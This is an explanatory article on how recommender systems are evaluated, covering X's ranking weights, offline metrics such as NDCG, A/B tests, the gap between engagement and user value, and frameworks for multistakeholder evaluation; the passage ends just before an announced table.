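# Evaluating Recommender Systems for Societal Risk, Knowledge Diffusion and Market Effects

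## What recommender systems do and how they are usually scored

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user. Social media feeds, music playlists, news apps and the suggestion rows of online shops all use one. An early example was Grundy, a program Elaine Rich created in 1979 that asked people a few questions, sorted them into types and suggested books to match. Modern systems mostly learn from users' behaviour instead of asking questions. Most combine collaborative filtering, which suggests what people with similar histories liked, with content-based filtering, which suggests items that resemble what the user already chose.

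A catalogue may hold millions of items and a screen holds a handful, so the order in which a recommender system ranks them matters a great deal. Evaluating the system means measuring the effects of that order and comparing them with what a different order would have produced. In practice, companies mostly measure engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares, comments and time spent. Academics mostly measure how well a system predicts that behaviour in old data.

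### From candidates to an ordered list

X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish much of its recommender code, so its For You feed makes a convenient worked example. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, started from the finished feed in the 2025 version and traced each decision back to the code behind it. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from elsewhere on the platform. It drops posts older than 48 hours, duplicates and posts the user has already seen. A machine-learning model then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of each of 15 reactions, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

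$$S = \sum_k w_k p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives it. A few multipliers adjust the score, and further filters can remove spam or gore. The last step places advertisements and account suggestions among the ranked posts.

Suppose a local reporter posts that the city council will vote on a new bike lane. Ana does not follow the reporter, but people with similar tastes have been reacting to the post, so it enters the pool. A holiday photo from a friend Ana follows also enters the pool. Both posts are a few hours old and new to Ana, and they pass the filters. The table shows their scores, calculated with three of the weights that X used in 2023, as listed in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026). The probabilities are invented.

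| Reaction | Weight | Reporter's post: probability | Weighted | Friend's photo: probability | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.32 | 0.160 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.02 | 0.270 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| Score | | | 0.340 | | 0.197 |

Ana is three times as likely to like the photo, but a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, so the reporter's post scores higher. By default, the 2025 code then multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account that posted it, though the live value may differ. This lowers the reporter's post to 0.255, which is still above the photo's score, so Ana sees the post first. If the reporter had written it as a reply to someone else, another factor of 0.75 would have lowered its score to 0.191, and the photo would have ranked first.

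In August 2026 X published a new set of weights, in which a reply counts 5.0. If nothing else in the example changes, the reporter's post drops to 0.128 and the photo to 0.180, so the photo now ranks higher even though Ana's predicted behaviour is the same. Li and Gao distinguish between estimating how people will react, which is forecasting, and setting the weights, which is a judgement by the company. Outsiders could not examine that judgement in the 2025 release, because all 30 weights default to zero and the real values are stored elsewhere. The August 2026 release did include working values. One of them makes copying a post's link count as much as 40 likes, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

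Newer designs keep most of this outline. In X's description of its 2026 code, a transformer derived from the company's Grok language model makes the predictions, but the system still gathers posts from two sources and combines the predictions with weights. Other companies have turned to generative recommenders, which produce a list of items much as a language model produces words. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) finds that these usually serve as the candidate-gathering step. Even OneRec, which can replace the whole sequence, works best that way. Time in the app rose by only 0.01% when users saw OneRec's own top picks, compared with 0.54% when a separate model chose from its 512 candidates.

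### Scoring on past data

The cheapest way to score a recommender system is to test it on a log of past behaviour, without live users. A researcher hides part of the log, has the system use the rest to rank items for each user, and checks whether the hidden items rank near the top. An item counts as relevant if the hidden part shows that the user clicked it, bought it or rated it highly. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, trace the method to search engines, starting with the Cranfield experiments that Cyril Cleverdon and colleagues ran in the 1960s.

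Precision is the share of recommended items that are relevant. If two items in a list of five are relevant, precision is 2/5, or 0.4, regardless of their positions. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) takes position into account. A relevant item at position $i$ adds $1/\log_2(i+1)$ to the discounted cumulative gain (DCG), so one in first place adds 1 and one in fifth place adds about 0.39. NDCG is the list's DCG divided by the highest DCG that any ordering could reach, so a perfect ordering scores 1.

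Take five items of which a user likes exactly two, and two systems that order them differently:

| Position | Credit for a relevant item | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | relevant | |
| 2 | 0.631 | | |
| 3 | 0.500 | relevant | |
| 4 | 0.431 | | relevant |
| 5 | 0.387 | | relevant |
| Precision | | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DCG | | 1.500 | 0.818 |
| NDCG | | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The best possible order puts both relevant items first and has a DCG of 1.631. Each system's NDCG is its DCG divided by 1.631. Both systems have the same precision, but System A is clearly better for anyone who reads only the first few items.

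Both measures are limited by what the log records. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, point out that such tests reward a system for finding what the user already found, when the point of a recommendation is often to turn up something better. If the old system never showed Ana a film she would have loved, the log has no record of her interest, and a new system that recommends the film gets a miss. Statistical corrections can adjust for how often the old system showed each item, but they cannot score a good item that the user never had the chance to see.

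Offline gains also depend on which methods a recommender is compared with. *Exploring the Landscape of Recommender Systems Evaluation* (Bauer, Zangerle and Said, 2024) recounts that when Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues re-ran 12 published neural recommenders, carefully tuned simpler methods beat 11 of them. Offline scores are a reasonable way to discard bad ideas before users see them, but they are weak evidence of how people will respond to the ideas that pass.

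### Scoring on live users

Companies usually run an A/B test before they switch to a new version of a recommender system. They randomly assign users to groups, give each group a different version over the same days, and compare the groups on clicks, time spent, retention (how many people come back) or revenue. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain is evidence that the version caused it.

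The Chinese shopping site 1688 ran such a test from September 24 to October 9, 2026. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that the new ranker raised the total value of goods sold by 3.4% compared with the generative recommender already in use. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.8% to 6.1%. The new ranker therefore very probably increased sales, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

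Other companies run similar tests but report different outcomes. In Brazil, the short-video app Kwai gave a new version to 7.32% of devices for a week and compared them with another 14.64%. Time spent per device rose by 0.37% and the number of users still active on day seven rose by 0.19%, according to *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026). Taobao Flash Shopping ran a test on 2% of its traffic for eight days, and *DeGRe* (2026) reports gains of 2.85% in click-through rate, 2.14% in orders and 3.75% in sales value. After a first test of a new candidate source raised total reading time by 1.70%, Tencent launched the source but kept a holdback group, a set of users who stayed without it so that the comparison could continue. *TGR* (2026) reports that the gains in clicks and reading time grew larger and steadier over the longer period. A one-week test could not have shown whether the gains would grow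 or fade.

Effects of a fraction of a percent are worth having at this scale, but detecting them takes very large groups. Most of the outcomes are platform-centric metrics, which measure success for the company that runs the system and can differ from what users value.

### Exposure and baseline

The 1688 team also looked at tail items, the many products that each attract little attention, and counted exposures separately from clicks. An exposure occurs each time the system shows an item to a user, whether or not the user reacts. The separation matters because a ranker can change how often people see an item, how readily they click on it, or both. Say a ranker shows a seller's lamp 1,000 times and draws 30 clicks, a rate of 3%. A new ranker shows it 2,000 times and draws 50. The seller has more visitors, while the click-through rate has dropped to 2.5%, and a report that gave only one of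 the two figures would mislead. (On 1688 exposures per user, clicks per user and clicks per exposure all rose for tail items.)

Exposure also covers cases where a post affects someone who doesn't click on it. Ana may read the reporter's post and decide to attend the council meeting without tapping anything. An evaluator who counts exposures has to decide when a post counts as shown. A post that the system loaded far down the feed, where Ana never scrolled, should probably not count.

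These figures mean little without a baseline, the alternative ranking used for comparison. In the 1688 test, the new ranker raised sales by 3.4% over the site's existing generative recommender and by 25.3% over a traditional one. A company deciding whether to replace its current recommender needs the 3.4% figure, because it measures the gain over the system already in use.

Studies of how personalised ranking affects society need a different baseline, and researchers often use a feed that shows the newest posts first. In one study listed by Li and Gao, Guess and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to such a feed during the 2020 US election. Similar feeds also matter for regulation, since the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) describes Australian rules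 that would let people opt out of algorithmic feeds. It also cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations. A newest-first feed is easy to define and reproduce, but it is not neutral because it favours whoever posts most often.

### Who is affected

The post about the bike lane affects more people than Ana. The reporter is a producer, the general term for anyone whose items a system recommends, such as a creator, publisher, artist or seller. The reporter's audience depends on where the system places the post. X is the platform and earns money from users' attention. The shopkeeper on the affected street has no account but will still have to live with the council's decision.

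An ordinary A/B test measures effects on users and the platform's income. It measures effects on producers only if someone decides to include them, and it has no group for the shopkeeper. European law does take account of people in that position. As Bekavac and Mayer explain, the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create for elections, civic discourse and public health, among other things, and it lists the design of recommender systems as a factor. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) argue in *De-centering the (Traditional) User* for multistakeholder evaluation, which assesses a system's impact on each party it affects.

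### How often research measures more than accuracy

Said and colleagues write that measures of diversity, novelty and fairness remain rare in evaluation-focused papers, 32% of which use a single metric and over 70% three or fewer. The percentages come from a review by Bauer and colleagues of 57 papers from 2017 to 2022. Of these, 38 ran offline experiments, 12 ran user studies and six ran live tests. Precision appears in 22 papers and NDCG in 20. Item coverage, the share of the catalogue that a system ever recommends, appears in three, or four counting a paper that the review lists under a separate label. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally exposure or sales fall across items, appears in two. Bauer and colleagues class 15 metrics as unrelated to accuracy, and ten of those occur only in the same two papers.

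The figure of "over 70%" is slightly too high because it includes ten papers that used no metric, most of them literature surveys. Of the remaining 47 papers, 32 (68%) used one to three metrics.

The larger caveat is the scope of the review by Bauer and colleagues, which covered research about evaluation methods and excluded papers that only propose and test a new recommender. They searched a database of computing literature, which may well omit a political scientist's field experiment, and they decline to generalise to the whole field. Specialists in evaluation probably measure at least as broadly as other researchers, though. *Evaluating Recommender Systems* (Zangerle and Bauer, 2022) had already given them a framework for choosing goals, methods, data and metrics, but Said and colleagues judge that such frameworks have so far had little influence on standard practice.

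## Why engagement cannot stand in for value

Evaluators rely on engagement partly because it is easy to record and partly because there is a reasonable argument for it. If Ana keeps opening an app and reading what it shows her, she presumably gets some value from it. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. They have usually trusted revealed preferences more, because what people say may not predict what they do.

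Inferring value from behaviour can go wrong in at least four ways. People do things they later regret. A count of choices doesn't show how much each choice was worth to the person who made it. Recommendations can harm people whose behaviour the company never records, and some effects appear only after a test ends.

### Watching more than one wants to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has nearly finished. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would be a safer guess. The paper's model assumes that the platform sincerely wants its users to be happy, so anything that goes wrong in the model results from the platform misreading behaviour, not from greed.

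In the model, a user sees items one at a time and has two selves. The reflective self gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item while it is still interested, and gives up $W$, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability $q$. The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability $p$ (moreishness, in the paper's terms), the last item leads the user straight to the next one, whatever the reflective self wants.

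A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each item yields a net gain of $\bar v - W$. The unwanted part lasts $p/(1-p)$ items, each of which costs the user $W$ and gives nothing back. Adding the parts gives the expected session length $T$ and the user's expected net utility $S$:

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

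The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away and $T$ drops to zero. The table uses invented values of 1 for $W$ and 1.3 for $\bar v$.

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting feed | 0.900 | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 3.9 |
| Harder to stop | 0.900 | 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
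| Harder still to stop | 0.900 | 0.80 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

The platform can observe session length but not utility. An A/B test would show the same 30% rise in session length for both feeds with 13-item sessions, although one has made the user better off and the other has removed all the benefit of visiting. If the company responded to the rise by making the feed even harder to stop, its engagement figures would look excellent until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero utility.

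Moreishness is not always bad, since a video that is hard to turn off may also be more enjoyable. Suppose $\bar v$ rises in step with $p$, from 1.3 to a maximum of 1.7. Utility then peaks at 4.0, when $p$ is 0.5 and sessions last 11 items. A company that kept maximising session length would reach 16.5 items and a utility of zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to what the user wants up to 11 items, after which longer sessions mean lower utility.

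In this model, return visits are a better sign of value than session length, because the reflective self decides whether to return. They still show only that the user expects a net benefit, so a feed worth 3.9 and a feed worth 0.1 both bring the user back. The model also assumes that users predict their own benefit correctly, which people with a strong habit may not do, and it treats the reflective self's wishes as the true ones, which is a philosophical choice. It cannot show how often real feeds are in the bad range, so someone has to ask users to find that out.

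### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed users of Twitter (now X) for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collected the data. Between February 11 and 27, 2023, they recruited US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker had chosen for each person, while a cover hid those tweets from view. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed, as a baseline.

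Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets shuffled together. They judged whether the author sounded angry, sad, anxious or happy, and reported how the tweet made them feel. For each political tweet, they also reported its leaning, whether it expressed hostility towards the other political side, and whether it changed their opinion of people on the left and right. Finally, for every tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

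The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. People could take part up to four times. According to the 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues, people agreed to take part 2,504 times, which led to 1,730 usable responses from 806 people. On average, the two timelines the study compared shared 2.35 of their ten tweets, or almost a quarter.

The table gives the main differences in standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread between participants' averages in the newest-first timeline.

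| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 SD |
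| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

An earlier version of the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives some of these results as percentages. Of the political tweets in the ranked selection, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the newest-first timeline. Both kinds of tweet were about a fifth more common in the ranked selection.

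Readers reported more of all four emotions with Twitter's ranked timeline. The researchers had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, since Twitter tested its rankers for their effect on retention. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline. When asked, however, participants preferred its tweets only slightly overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in a timeline sorted by date.

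Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preference. They scored roughly 20 tweets per participant by the participant's answers (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and kept the top ten. This timeline was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, and readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranker. Ranking by stated preference may therefore reinforce views readers already hold. Twitter's ranker, by contrast, showed a larger share of political tweets from the other side than the newest-first timeline did (16% versus 11%).

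The drawback may be fixable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, attacks became much rarer and the share of agreeable content did not rise. This analysis was exploratory, and the engagement ranker had already picked about half of the tweets in the small candidate pool. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome.

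The main comparison is stronger, though it covers two weeks in 2023. Participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats. Labeling the tweets' content with GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results, so readers' biases probably do not explain the differences. The audit cannot show whether the bad feelings last. In the Facebook and Instagram experiment by Guess and colleagues, feeds had no significant effect, even over three months, on affective polarization (people's dislike of the opposing side relative to their own).

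A ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, which may explain part of the difference. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, avoided this problem by examining only posts from followed accounts. They collected the feeds of 715 US users in September and October 2024 and had a language model rate how strongly each post expressed 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring. On average, users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values expressed by the accounts they followed, and of −0.15 with the values that made X more likely to promote a post.

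Both correlations are modest, and the negative one came mostly from Democrats. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a second, preregistered study it was slightly positive for Republicans. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, while replies matched them poorly and, among Democrats, had a slight negative correlation with them. Since X weights a predicted reply much more heavily than a like, people who argued with posts they disliked may have caused the ranker to show them more of those posts. This explanation is plausible but rests on few replies, because the researchers could label only 961 reactions from 149 people.

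### Counting choices without weighing them

Engagement can mislead even if nobody regrets a click. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a system that shows two items on each visit. The user takes the item that appeals more at that moment, or takes the outside option of doing something else. A popular item has the same average value $V_P$ for everyone. A niche item is worth a large amount, $(1-f)/f$, to a small fraction $f$ of users, its fans, and −1 to everyone else. Niche items therefore average zero across all users, the same as the outside option.

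Random variation in mood is added to each value. If the two items shown have values $V_1$ and $V_2$, a standard result for choices of this kind gives

$$\text{engagement} = \frac{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}{1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}} \qquad\qquad \text{utility} = \ln\left(1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}\right)$$

Here engagement is the probability that the user picks one of the recommended items, and utility is the average value of whatever the user ends up doing. If ten of 100 users are fans and $V_P$ is 1, a niche item is worth 9 to a fan.

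| What the system shows | Engagement: fans | Engagement: others | Engagement: all | Utility: fans | Utility: others | Utility: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular items to everyone | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| One popular and one niche item to everyone | 100.0% | 75.5% | 78.0% | 9.00 | 1.41 | 2.17 |
| The mixed pair to fans, two popular items to others | 100.0% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 9.00 | 1.86 | 2.58 |

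Moving everyone to the mixed pair raises average utility by 16% and lowers engagement by 6.5 percentage points. Fans gain far more than the others lose, but most fans were already choosing something, and engagement counts each choice once no matter how much the person enjoys it. A company that judged the change by first-visit clicks would reject it.

The loss of engagement can be temporary, because the mixed pair also helps the system identify the fans. Fans pick the niche item almost every time and other users pick it 9% of the time, so the system can return most people to popular items within a few visits. Once it has classified everyone correctly, as in the last row, engagement is higher than at the start.

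If one person in ten is a fan, a patient company could reach the better policy by following engagement alone. But Besbes and colleagues prove that, however patient the company is, there is a share of fans below which showing only popular items maximises engagement. With fewer fans, the eventual gain in engagement is smaller, while everyone else still has to sit through an item they dislike.

They propose a policy that starts with the mixed pair and switches to popular items if the user's choices suggest the user is not a fan. For very rare fans and a company that values the next visit at 99% of the current one, this policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. For a company that values only the current visit, engagement falls by 10.6% and utility rises by 29.3%. The loss of engagement can be so small because a list can include an experiment alongside a safe choice.

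I would not carry the figure of about 50% over to a real service, since it follows from how the model defines a fan.

The model requires enjoyment of niche items to average zero across users, so fans' enjoyment grows without limit as fans become rarer. When Besbes and colleagues simulated a smoother spread of tastes, engagement and utility diverged only where a large enough majority disliked niche items. The model is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

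### Costs to people outside the measurement

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok and Instagram users are glad the apps exist. They asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks. The experimenters would later draw an amount at random, and a student would receive that offer only if their answer implied they would accept it, so asking for too much could mean missing a good offer.

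The students answered under three conditions, and their average answers changed from wanting money to offering it:

| Condition | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users deactivate while other students carry on | want $55 | want $47 |
| Users deactivate while the experimenters also ask other students to | want $39 | want $37 |
| All participants on campus deactivate: users' answers | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
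| All participants on campus deactivate: answers including non-users | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

By the usual method of valuing a product, which uses only the top row, the apps are worth about $50 a month to their users. But part of that sum is compensation for being the only one left out. As more students join, those who stay away miss more, until some join an app they would rather not have. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Among users who wished the app would go away, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Engagement figures count these people as satisfied customers and leave out non-users, just as they leave out the shopkeeper on Ana's street.

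An ordinary A/B test has the same limitation, because it changes one person's feed while nearly everyone else's stays the same. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), the journal article on the experiment, argues that standard measures of consumer benefit are also limited in this way, because they treat everyone else's consumption as fixed.

The estimated share of users in the trap depends on the question asked. By their dollar answers, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without it. By contrast, only 5% of participants wanted a world without a maps app. Students on a campus probably face more social pressure than most adults, so the dollar amounts may not apply elsewhere. The experiment also measured the value of whole apps, so it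 cannot show how much of the harm a different ranker would remove.

### Effects that outlast the test

Companies usually test a new ranker for one or two weeks before launch, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper grew out of a workshop where 18 specialists from seven large platforms and several research institutions compared what they had learned. It includes two cases in which a short test gave the wrong answer about the company's own figures.

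YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks watch time was down 0.5%, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group that had kept the old ranking. Facebook did the opposite, removing some of the quality terms, such as the clickbait penalty, from the feeds of a random group. A month later these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but two years later they were less active than other users.

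Clicks can be a poor measure of value, probably because people click on a misleading headline before they can know that the article is poor. The click is recorded immediately, but any loss of trust shows up only later, when people visit less often. Changes in what producers make or what a society believes may take even longer to appear.

### Why platforms keep engagement, and what they add to it

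Engagement is still useful. Platforms can collect huge amounts of it from every active user at almost no cost, and it contains information about what people like. Platforms that kept some users on a roughly newest-first feed for months or years found those users spent much less time on the service and were less likely to return. In the experiment by Guess and colleagues, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

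Newest-first feeds had a higher share of posts from untrustworthy sources than the ordinary feeds did, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. This comparison makes ranking by engagement look somewhat better than it is, because the ordinary feeds also used quality terms that pushed such sources down. Workshop participants reported that predicted engagement alone often favors lower-quality content, especially on politics and health. In 2021 Facebook stopped using the likelihood that a user would comment on or share a political post to rank it higher.

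Quality signals are scores for an item that do not depend on who is looking at it, such as a rating of how informative it is or a prediction that it is spam. Participants generally believed that many quality signals improve long-term retention. Engagement can also serve as a quality signal if the platform checks who is engaging. An internal Facebook study of comments in 2020 found that comments that drew reactions from a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than ones that appealed to one side.

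Platforms can also ask a random sample of users about a single post, such as whether it was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys in ranking. A small share of very active users supplies most of the reactions in engagement data, and random sampling corrects for this. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook factored predicted answers to the worth-your-time question into its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

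Surveys have their own problems. Few people answer them, so a platform has to predict everyone else's answers, and one company reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual responses. Answers also change with the wording, for example when a question asks whether a post would make people angry instead of whether it makes the respondent angry. On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, which is presumably why YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

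Settings that let users control their feeds produce even less data, since at most a few percent of users change them. What users choose also depends heavily on the default. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Neither figure is simply the share of people who prefer a feed without like counts.

In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention, although several platforms had told them that it could. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) has since provided some. The company asked random viewers of short videos how well the video matched their interests. Its existing rules for guessing interests from behaviour had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers disagreed with more than half of the matches.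 A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2%.

Meta then tested the new model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and retention improved. The model takes the main ranker's predictions of engagement as its inputs, so the survey answers changed how the system uses the behavioural data rather than replacing it. The survey question covered only how well a video matched the user's interests, and a video can match Ana's interests perfectly and still be false or keep her up until two in the morning.

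Broader survey questions are much harder to use. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move measures such as well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. A simple two-group experiment needs about 6,300 survey respondents in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 SD reliably. Even then, a result of zero would apply only to the direct effect on individual users, not to effects that arise because publishers change what they produce.

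## Deciding which effects to measure, and for whom

Suppose a city asks an evaluator whether a local news app is good for its residents. The evaluator could use the app's records to measure whether a resident finished an article about a bike lane, how many new readers the article's reporter gained, or what share of users saw any story about a vote before it took place. A ranker can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others. The evaluator should decide which effects count, and for whom, before looking at any results, because it is easy to favour the measures that came out well after seeing them.

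### Five published frameworks

Researchers have published several frameworks for this step. Zangerle and Bauer start from the goal of the evaluation, and Burke and colleagues start from the people a system affects. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) starts from a list of values. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) sorts the outcomes measured in 144 articles. *Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Garber and colleagues, 2025) offers formulas for the aims behind the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

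| Framework | What the evaluator writes down | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Zangerle and Bauer | The goal, the stakeholders and the properties to test, then the hypothesis, controls and type of experiment | Which goal to adopt |
| Burke and colleagues | Everyone affected, what each group wants, and a metric that the group has checked | How much weight each group gets |
| Stray and colleagues | A value, its meaning for this system, an indicator and a design that might promote it | Which of the 31 values matter most |
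| Pappalardo and colleagues | An outcome and the level at which it appears | Whether the outcome is good or bad |
| Felfernig and colleagues | A formula for each environmental, social or economic aim, and the item data it needs | Whether the people affected share the aim |

Zangerle and Bauer warn that a poorly defined objective inevitably leads to a poor evaluation. As an example of a precise goal, they quote Schröder and colleagues' aim of finding the algorithm and settings that bring the highest turnover on a particular shopping site when it lists four products below the one on screen. This makes the purpose of the test clear, but it covers only sales, so a precise goal can still be narrow.

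To avoid too narrow a view, Burke and colleagues have the evaluator look for six kinds of stakeholder. The first three are the consumer, the producer and the company that runs the system. Upstream stakeholders contribute to the producer's work, such as a photographer who earns a fee when the bike lane story runs. Downstream stakeholders are affected by what consumers do next, such as the shopkeeper if Ana speaks at the council meeting. Third parties, such as a media regulator, have an interest in the system without using it. The evaluator interviews people from each group and can stop when further interviews reveal nothing new.

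Each group may need its own measure. For musicians, Burke and colleagues give the example of counting the people outside an artist's regular audience who played a recommended song to the end, then dividing by the size of the regular audience. A singer with 200 regular listeners and 50 such new listeners scores 0.25. A star with a million regular listeners and 50,000 new ones scores only 0.05, but this is no cause for concern because most people already know the star's music.

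Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025), in *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, tried this kind of consultation for Monasterium.net, an online archive of medieval charters. In March 2025 they held hour-long discussions with five groups of five people, from archivists to publishers. Every group wanted relevant recommendations, and there was strong opposition to recommending documents because they were popular. One participant said that a document nobody had looked at for 150 years might be interesting for that reason.

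Participants in the study disagreed about whether to give all collections equal visibility or to favour the best documents. Of two researchers in the same group, one wanted only the charters they were looking for and the other wanted to be challenged. The study produced eight directions for metrics but did not settle these conflicts. All 25 participants were experts with links to the archive, so the discussions could not show what a casual visitor would want.

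The choice of participants also affects which values get attention. Stray and colleagues merged four earlier collections of values, then refined the result with about 40 people from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. Civic engagement and environmental sustainability did not emerge as particularly relevant to online platforms, but both stayed on the list. Felfernig and colleagues began with the UN goals instead and put the environment first. Their opening formula averages the carbon footprint of the items a system recommends. Sellers often do not supply this data, so they also suggest reporting the share of items with a label. A shop that knows the footprint of 10% of its catalogue can infer little about the rest from the average.

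### The level at which an effect appears

Pappalardo and colleagues distinguish effects on individual users, items, models and the whole system. If a shop recommends a lamp more often and sells 100 more of them, that is an increase at the item level. If the buyers would otherwise have bought a different lamp at the same price, each buyer's spending and the shop's total sales are unchanged, so there is no effect at the individual or systemic level. The only model-level outcome is the gradual degradation of generative AI models, which most evaluations of recommender systems can leave out.

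To make findings comparable, the survey merges overlapping terms and treats popularity bias as a form of concentration. This can hide differences between the three meanings of popularity bias that *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) finds in the literature: the recommended items are popular overall, a few items get most of the recommendations, or a user's recommendations differ in popularity from what that user usually chooses. Only the second is concentration. If someone who usually chooses chart hits is recommended chart hits, there is popularity bias in the first sense but not the third.

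### From a value to a number

Evaluators can't measure a value such as "an informed public" directly, so they first narrow it to a construct, a defined quality that a group of people can have more or less of. An indicator is a calculation that stands in for the construct, and a data source supplies the figures for it. Stray and colleagues describe human ratings of items as a third main source, besides behavioural records and surveys. These ratings can capture qualities such as importance, but they are expensive and raters may disagree.

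For the news app, the chain might look like this:

| Construct | Indicator | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| People know the main facts about public decisions | Knowledge test: share of quiz questions answered correctly | Survey of a random sample |
| People get news on a topic from several independent outlets | Source mix: average number of outlets seen by each reader of the topic | Exposure records and a list of who owns each outlet |
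| Important news reaches most people | Reach: share of users who saw at least one story on the topic | Exposure records and editors' ratings of importance |

Editors at Sweden's public broadcaster already rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan.

The three indicators can move in different directions. In the invented figures below, the app replaces a newest-first feed with a ranker that shows stories about the council vote mainly to people likely to read them.

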